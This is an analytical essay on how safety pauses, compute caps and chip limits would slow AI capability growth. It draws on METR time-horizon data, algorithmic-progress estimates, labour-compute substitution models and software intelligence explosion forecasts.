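# Safety and regulatory limits on AI compute scaling, and their effect on capability timelines

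## Compute scaling and the ways it can be slowed

Compute scaling means building each generation of AI models with far more computing work than the last. "Compute" refers to both that work and the chips that do it. AI capabilities have grown alongside compute for years, and some people now want that growth to slow. They include the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Growth could slow if companies stop work for safety reasons, laws restrict large projects, chips and electricity run short, or governments agree on limits. A pause temporarily stops a stated activity. Pacing is milder and deliberately slows the growth of frontier capabilities (those of the most advanced models) without stopping it for good.

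### What a training run is, and what compute pays for

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set during a training run. Software has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Developers make the best use of extra compute by increasing both at about the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute needs only about twice the data. This is one reason why *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, treats compute as a tighter bottleneck than data.

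This first, broad stage is called pretraining. Narrower training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

Training compute is the compute used to produce one model. Developers also need compute for experiments, mostly trial runs that test new ideas, and for serving customers. Training and experiments together make up R&D compute. Experiments yield algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that methods become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, while Epoch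 AI has estimated about six times. Effective compute accounts for both the training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so a run with methods four times as efficient as before counts as a run four times as large.

Developers keep scaling compute because it has worked. In 1980, nobody could have afforded the compute used for GPT-4. Many researchers had expected general AI to come from the right theory of intelligence, but simple methods succeeded once computation became cheap. Returns are also fairly predictable when averaged over many tasks, which makes a large budget easier to defend, and the reward for success is the automation of paid work. More compute may also lead to better algorithms. In chess engines and some kinds of mathematical solver, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. This would make sense if testing ideas takes a lot of computing,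 though Epoch AI calls that conclusion speculative.

### How fast compute has grown

In a 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Roldán estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's total R&D compute for 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and found that it grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

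Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was still rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is only a rough measure of training compute because it also covers serving customers. Epoch AI's figure for the growth of compute capacity is lower, at 2.6 times in a year. If these growth rates hold, the leading developers are taking a growing share of the chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

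### Two measures of capability

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR pays professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long people take, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster.

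The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (hereafter "the capabilities index"), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, but a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which inflates some scores.

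Most of the horizons below are round figures from METR, as reported in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the index scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126.2 |
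| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162.5 |

METR's longest time-horizon estimates are imprecise. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

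In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new results cover much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged: METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated time horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available late in 2026. His estimate is an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal capability index, not a METR measurement.

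The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every four months from 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. The capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared; among models without reasoning training, the figure is 6. Epoch AI roughly equates five points with one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the horizon's measured rate since 2024. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. The trend would put the top score near 169 in December, but Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, so earlier and later scores may not be exactly comparable.

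Equal steps on either scale do not necessarily represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

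Naam makes a more basic complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using internal company data, he argues that models reach 80% success only on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own upward adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take capable newcomers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier work. A 16-hour horizon is therefore best read as a point on a trend, and is poor evidence that a model can replace two days of an experienced researcher's work.

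### What a slowdown can act on

Limits can apply to the stock of chips, the size of a single training run, the share of compute that goes to research, the use of AI in research, and the public release of models.

A limit on chip supply slows growth in compute but does not reduce the existing stock, because chips already in data centres would keep working even if deliveries stopped. Raw compute is also an incomplete measure of how much AI work those chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

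Rules about single training runs take two forms. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, and a developer that meets those duties may go ahead. A compute cap is an amount that a developer may not exceed. Even under a cap on single runs, a developer can use its remaining chips for experiments, or for reinforcement learning if the rule counts only pretraining.

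The share of compute used for research can fall even without regulation. If a company's total compute triples in a year while growing customer demand cuts research from 60% of the total to 30%, its R&D compute grows by only 50%.

The use of AI in research is harder to see from outside. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused this, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this. If the estimate is roughly right, a limit that counts only FLOP would not restrict a large source of faster progress.

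Delaying the release of a finished model need not delay capability, because the developer's researchers can still use it to write code, run experiments and prepare its successor. For example, Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise says that the speed-up is much harder to see in charts of public models alone. METR's tracker lists only public models, so a postponed launch looks like slower progress there even when work inside the company has advanced. A long hold could still slow research indirectly, since revenue from customers helps to pay for the next chips.

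### Three shapes of slowdown

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours today and the horizon doubles every four months. With no slowdown, it would reach a work-month (167 hours) in about 14 months and a work-year (about 2,000 hours) in about 28 months.

A one-off delay shifts the whole curve to the right. If all progress stops for six months and then resumes at the old rate, both milestones arrive six months late. The sketch leaves out any overhang, meaning compute or methods that accumulate unused during the stop and allow faster progress afterwards.

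Slower growth lowers the slope of the trend, so later milestones are delayed more. If the growth rate halves, the horizon doubles every eight months instead of every four, and the wait for each milestone doubles. The horizon then reaches a work-month 14 months later and a work-year 28 months later than it otherwise would.

Under a fixed cap on all compute, effective compute can grow only through algorithmic progress. Suppose that before the cap, training compute grew fourfold a year and methods became 3.5 times as efficient each year. Compute then contributed 2 doublings of effective compute a year and methods contributed 1.8, a little under half of the total. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute, and methods keep improving at the same rate, the horizon's doubling time rises from about 4 months before the cap to 8.4 months after it.

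Methods may not keep improving at that rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the long-run rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth of compute for experiments, which is zero under such a cap. If, for illustration, the yearly contribution of better methods halved each year, the time horizon would level off near 115 hours and never reach a work-month.

| Case | Work-month arrives after | Work-year arrives after |
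|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 14 months | 28 months |
| Six-month stop | 20 months | 34 months |
| Growth rate halved | 27 months | 56 months |
| Cap, methods improve steadily | 29 months | 59 months |
| Cap, methods fade by half each year | never | never |

The first row is also an assumption, and a shaky one. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (2025) extended both historical trends. Doubling every four months gave month-long tasks by the end of 2027, and doubling every seven months gave them by the end of 2029. Neither projection includes a slowdown, yet they differ by two years, which is longer than the delay to the work-month in any finite case in the table.

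The estimated delay depends as much on the capability milestone as on the baseline. Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown based on OpenAI's spending projections and found that AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same slowdown would cause a seven-year delay. An estimate of delay therefore has little meaning unless it specifies both the baseline and the milestone.

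## How slower compute growth changes capability growth

To estimate how long a compute slowdown would delay a capability, forecasters need a rule that relates compute growth to capability growth. Whitfill and colleagues derive one from two equations and two historical trends. In their rule, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. The most disputed assumption is that better methods come from running more experiments.

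### The proportional-growth model

The model starts from a capability equation, Y = F(AC). Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of methods, so AC is effective compute. F can be almost any smooth function, but the equation assumes that doubling A has the same effect on the horizon as doubling C.

A research equation then describes how methods improve:

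dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A rises, and E is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve. The equation's form comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. If A^β grows faster than E^λ, the growth rate of methods falls, and if it grows more slowly, the rate rises. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At recent growth rates this adjustment takes months, so part of the effect of a slowdown is delayed.

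The horizon's growth rate equals the growth rate of C plus that of A, multiplied by γ, the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, the result is:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly steady rates, which in this model implies that γ was constant. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be 0.95, based on earlier work on OpenAI. Ten times the training compute would then make the horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stayed the same. Ten times the total R&D compute would eventually make it 7.7 times as long, because the extra experiments would also improve methods. The slowdown forecasts use only the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, so they do not require estimates of γ or λ/β.

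The research equation leaves out human researchers. When they are included, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do research well enough to speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for models built with the same methods. The slope should also be the same for families built with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each include models of several sizes. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

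The researchers fitted one shared slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906), but the curves flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so its largest models had more parameters without more data. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error with a better balance of parameters and data. This raised the R² to 0.949.

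The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and the researchers do not call it decisive. It also tests only the capability equation, because comparing large and small models built with the same methods cannot show whether more experiments produce better methods.

The remaining flattening could greatly affect the forecasts. When the researchers allowed the trend line to curve, the fit improved to 0.972, and the forecast delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing, the straight-line forecasts understate the delay.

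### The projections, and what 2026 has changed

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–30 pace. On this path, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As mentioned earlier, this slowdown delays month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because the task horizon at that reliability is shorter, so it has further to grow when the slowdown begins.

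These forecasts rely on outdated horizon data. They assume a doubling time of seven months, but the recent doubling time is four months. If the faster pace holds, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability around mid-2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown begins. The slowdown would then not cause the forecast four-year delay to that milestone, though it could still delay later ones.

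The spending forecast is also more than a year old, but spending so far can't show whether growth will slow in 2028, which is the part of the forecast that matters here. OpenAI's yearly compute spending recently tripled, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

The faster horizon growth is hard to explain with the proportional rule. Under that rule, a drop in doubling time from seven months to four would require R&D compute growth to rise from about 3.3 times a year to about 8 times. Spending has grown three to four times a year, which falls well short of that even with cheaper computation. Spending is only a rough guide to R&D compute, but the gap suggests that something besides compute growth has contributed, possibly reasoning training or AI help with research. The rule may still describe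 what happens when compute growth slows, but a ratio estimated on data from 2018 to 2025 no longer describes the current pace.

### A worked slowdown

In the earlier example, going from a 16-hour horizon to a work-month takes about 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months at four months each. In the model, that pace depends on how fast R&D compute grows. Suppose compute was growing fivefold a year and its growth rate then halves. Because growth compounds, halving the rate means halving the logarithm of the annual multiple, so compute now grows by a factor of the square root of five, about 2.2, each year rather than 2.5. The horizon then doubles every eight months, and reaching a work-month takes 27 months.

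The same rule gives the waits for other growth rates:

| R&D compute growth per year | Horizon doubles every | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 4 months | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| 3x | 5.9 months | 20 months | 41 months |
| 2.2x | 8 months | 27 months | 56 months |
| 1.5x | 16 months | 54 months | 111 months |

These figures assume that the slowdown starts immediately. If growth instead halves after a year, the horizon has reached 128 hours by then, and the work-month arrives six weeks late, but the work-year still arrives almost 16 months late. A limit that takes a year to negotiate or enforce would therefore do little to delay milestones that are already close.

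### When compute stops growing

If all R&D compute is capped at a fixed level, E is constant and the research equation reduces to dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β). Its solution approaches A ∝ t^(1/β), where t is time. Methods keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

Whitfill and colleagues use only the ratio λ/β, so calculating the exact path under a cap requires a guess about β. If β is 1, methods improve by the same absolute amount each year. If they were becoming 3.5 times as efficient per year when the cap began, they would improve by a factor of 2.3 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.2 in the fifth. If compute had been growing fourfold a year before the cap, the horizon would take about 15 years to grow from 16 hours to a work-month. With β at 0.5, it would take about five and a half years. The model therefore implies a long delay under a complete freeze, but the length of that delay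 is very uncertain.

### How a cap on training runs weakens

A cap on the size of single training runs is much looser than a cap on total compute, because most R&D compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

Better methods also produce more capability from the same amount of training compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after about 2.1 years a run of 10^25 FLOP will match a 10^26 FLOP run that uses today's methods. At that rate, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall by two-thirds every year, and a legal threshold fixed in FLOP would correspond to more capable models each year.

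*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reached the figure of three times a year by fitting a statistical model to the history of language models. Several later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's sixfold estimate is based on its combined benchmark scores. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each capability level. Its weighted average was 60 times a year, but its median was 16 and its overall estimate was 20.

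In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that the error bars on published estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Anson Ho, who wrote it, guessed 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The estimates are uncertain partly because developers rarely disclose training compute and the statistical methods assume that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times lower than one of Ho's own estimates. Comparisons between models trained with equal compute are less affected by these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but clearly beats it on a standard knowledge test, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

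Two sets of experiments give lower estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found a combined gain of 1.57 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstructed the gains of 2012 to 2023 from individual inventions and found a gain of 2.1 times a year.

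| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 6x | 1.3 years |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10x | 1 year |
| MIRI's overall judgment | 20x | 9 months |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60x | 7 months |

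Some estimates agree only by coincidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also reports a roughly threefold gain per year, but in the cost of running models, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such matching numbers measure quite different things.

The highest rates are a poor guide to the effects of a cap that applies to every developer, because MIRI measured how little compute developers could use to reach a capability that a larger model might already have. One way to reduce that compute is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, there is no stronger teacher to learn from, so distillation cannot advance the frontier.

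When the cap limits only some developers, those who are behind can catch up quickly if methods spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their data and inventions secret, which would slow everyone else.

### Whether better methods need more compute

The estimated delay is considerably longer if progress in methods depends on compute growth. If it does, as it does in the model, halving compute growth doubles the wait for a work-month to 27 months. If methods keep improving 3.5-fold a year regardless, and compute had been growing fourfold, the wait is 18 months. The difference is far larger under a freeze on all compute, where the wait is about 15 years with β at 1 but 29 months if methods are unaffected.

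Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence that gains from better methods depend on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM, and removed newer features from a transformer to measure how much each contributed. Most features less than doubled efficiency. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made small training runs 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, but the gains overlapped.

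The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, the researchers attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more at larger scale. Together these two changes made up 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured in logarithms. On this account, much of the progress came from a few inventions whose benefits grew with training budgets, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. If budgets stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

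This would help to explain the otherwise odd figure of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a nearly millionfold difference in efficiency between them, but Epoch AI points out that their designs do not look a million times different.

The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, though, while the 2023 budget was about 10^22, so a small error in the slope would become a large error in the extrapolated gain. Ho and colleagues had also looked for this kind of scale dependence in their historical data and judged it negligible. But newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate in that data. I therefore think the controlled experiments are the better evidence that scale dependence exists, but weak evidence about its size at today's scale.

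Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) × T, to show what scale dependence would mean under a limit, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. With T fixed, better methods raise capability only until A reaches T, and further improvements have no effect until compute grows again. But they also point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing, and had little reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size. A cap would give them that reason.

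Better data may offer another way around the limit. Patel and Han found that better datasets gave a 12-fold efficiency gain from 2019 to 2025, compared with 3.7-fold from better models. Improving a dataset does not obviously require larger training runs. But careful filtering probably matters less for large models, which can absorb lower-quality text, and the supply of web text is limited. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on models, since much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory. That benefit disappears if runs can't get larger.

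*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used in the original papers behind 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they computed the same result more efficiently and could be checked without a full training run. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the development of new methods.

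His count leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to confirm that an idea holds up at scale, which could be a serious omission. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones, according to Epoch AI. Researchers under a cap might also abandon an invention that would have worked at large scale because it looked unimpressive in small tests. On the other hand, the papers report how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, and they could probably have managed with less.

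I don't think Barnett's results contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues. The experiments in the original transformer paper used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a strict cap might have allowed, yet most of the transformer's value appeared in runs hundreds of times larger. So a limit on training compute would reduce the gain from known methods even if researchers kept finding new ones at the same rate.

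Discovery also requires more compute over time. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount, Barnett found that the requirement rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need around 10^24 FLOP, and the typical hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100 chips. Caps at those levels could slow research, but they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A cap near the size of a frontier run would not restrict most of these experiments.

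## How AI that does AI research changes the effect of a limit

In the compute-only model, better methods come only from experiments, but someone also has to choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. AI systems now do part of that work. If more of this labour can make up for missing experiments, a compute limit delays progress less than the compute-only model implies. Otherwise, AI researchers have to wait for chips and the delay stays long.

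### Adding labour to the model

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation for better methods:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

L is research labour, and α is its weight relative to experimental compute. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. In it, 1% more labour always raises research input by α%, however scarce compute is. The growth of methods settles at:

growth of methods = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

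The earlier 45% estimate for halved compute growth comes from this formula and assumes that OpenAI's staff still grows 1.6-fold a year. The calculation sets α, the weight on labour, at 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. But in that work 0.67 is the weight on compute, and the value of 0.95 for λ/β follows only from that weight. Labour's weight should therefore be about a third, which changes the 45% estimate by only a few percentage points.

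Research labour matters more when compute stops growing. With α at one third, if research staff grew 1.6-fold a year, methods would become about 16% more efficient each year in the long run. If AI systems made research labour grow tenfold a year, efficiency would about double each year, still well short of the recent 3.5-fold annual gain.

AI systems that do research also run on chips. If the number of chips is fixed, these systems can do more research only if each chip does more research work or if AI takes over tasks that still need a human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two routes separately. It leaves out experiments, so it covers AI replacing people but not AI replacing experimental compute.

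### Substitutes and complements

The Cobb-Douglas form builds in the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

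The table describes a hypothetical laboratory with one unit of labour and one of experimental compute, equally weighted, which together produce one unit of research input. It shows how much the laboratory produces if AI multiplies its labour while compute stays fixed. The last column shows how much labour it needs to keep producing one unit after losing half its compute.

| σ | Output with 10x labour | Output with 1,000x labour | Labour needed if compute halves |
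|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 2x |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 1.6x |

At modest amounts of labour, the rows with σ of 0.5 and above differ by less than a factor of three. The differences grow once labour is very abundant, as it would be if AI fully automated research. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

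### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 company-years of data on headcount, wages, compute and compute prices to measure how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

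They then tried a second version, because testing ideas for larger models may require larger experiments. This version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well small tests predict large ones. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

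The two versions interpret the same history differently. One uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages while companies moved their spending towards it, as they would if chips could replace staff. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting more expensive presumably can't easily replace it.

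Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction makes little difference to the regression, but any change in it over time does. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first version is also less stable than the paper suggests. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 instead of above it.

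The choice of version determines whether progress in methods can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate when λ is larger than β, meaning that extra research effort speeds progress more than rising difficulty slows it. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if ideas become easier to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

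Under the second version, a cap on single training runs could also speed up work on methods. If the cap holds down training compute but leaves research compute alone, the same chips can run more near-frontier experiments, though developers still can't use the methods at full scale.

### The case for a software-driven acceleration

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, has developed much of the case that AI could accelerate its own development without more chips. Once AI automates AI research, better software makes the AI systems doing the research more capable and cheaper to run, and they then improve the software further. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns.

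In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Whether progress then accelerates further depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research input. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. They estimate r at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates further.

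The initial jump would weaken a compute limit even if r were below 1. At eight times the pace, five and a half years of improvements would take about eight months.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought itself calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to this view. Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is about 0.95 when compute and labour grow together, but drops to about 0.3 if compute is fixed and has two thirds of the weight, because only the labour share then counts. At that value, progress would slow down after the initial jump.

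Advocates reply that a laboratory with abundant labour would do different research. It could design its experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones, or move to problems that need less computation. Past data can't settle this, because no company has yet had vastly more research labour than its compute could support. Forethought responds similarly to the worry about data, arguing that software progress means getting the same capability from less data as well as less compute, so an acceleration need not depend on a growing supply of text. That is reasonable for learning algorithms, but the argument would be weaker if much of the past progress in methods came from better datasets.

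### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a model that includes both compute and automated research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the model, divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a developer's coding, a milestone called Automated Coder. In the second, it comes to match the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human help. Takeoff runs from the end of the first stage until AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

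The model divides compute in fixed proportions between training runs, experiments and AI coders. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how quickly the developer runs experiments, and research effort is that rate multiplied by research taste. Research effort raises software efficiency, though ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Higher efficiency increases effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can automate and how good its research taste is.

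Before the Automated Coder milestone, a compute slowdown has much the same effect as in the compute-only model. It reduces both training and experiments, and the help from partly automated coding is fairly small. The group's December 2025 revisions to its model give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Lower projections for compute and staff made the forecast for a milestone nearly equivalent to the Automated Coder about a year later. Counting experimental compute as an input to software progress added another year, and a smaller estimate of early AI help added about two.

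After the Automated Coder, coding labour is plentiful and experiments become the bottleneck. The median settings make coding and compute slight complements (σ is about 0.87), so more coding labour can raise throughput only up to a ceiling. Near that ceiling, throughput is proportional to experimental compute raised to the power 0.65. Halving experimental compute therefore cuts throughput by about 36%, and better coding cannot make up the loss.

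Better research taste can make up for a cut in experimental compute. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and moving from the median to that level would offset a roughly 7.5-fold cut. A limit during the takeoff period therefore causes a long delay only if taste improves slowly.

The modellers are very unsure whether better research taste alone would make AI research keep accelerating. In 38% of their simulations, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without extra compute or better coding. A freeze on chips would not stop the acceleration in those runs. In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and some runs stall until compute grows again.

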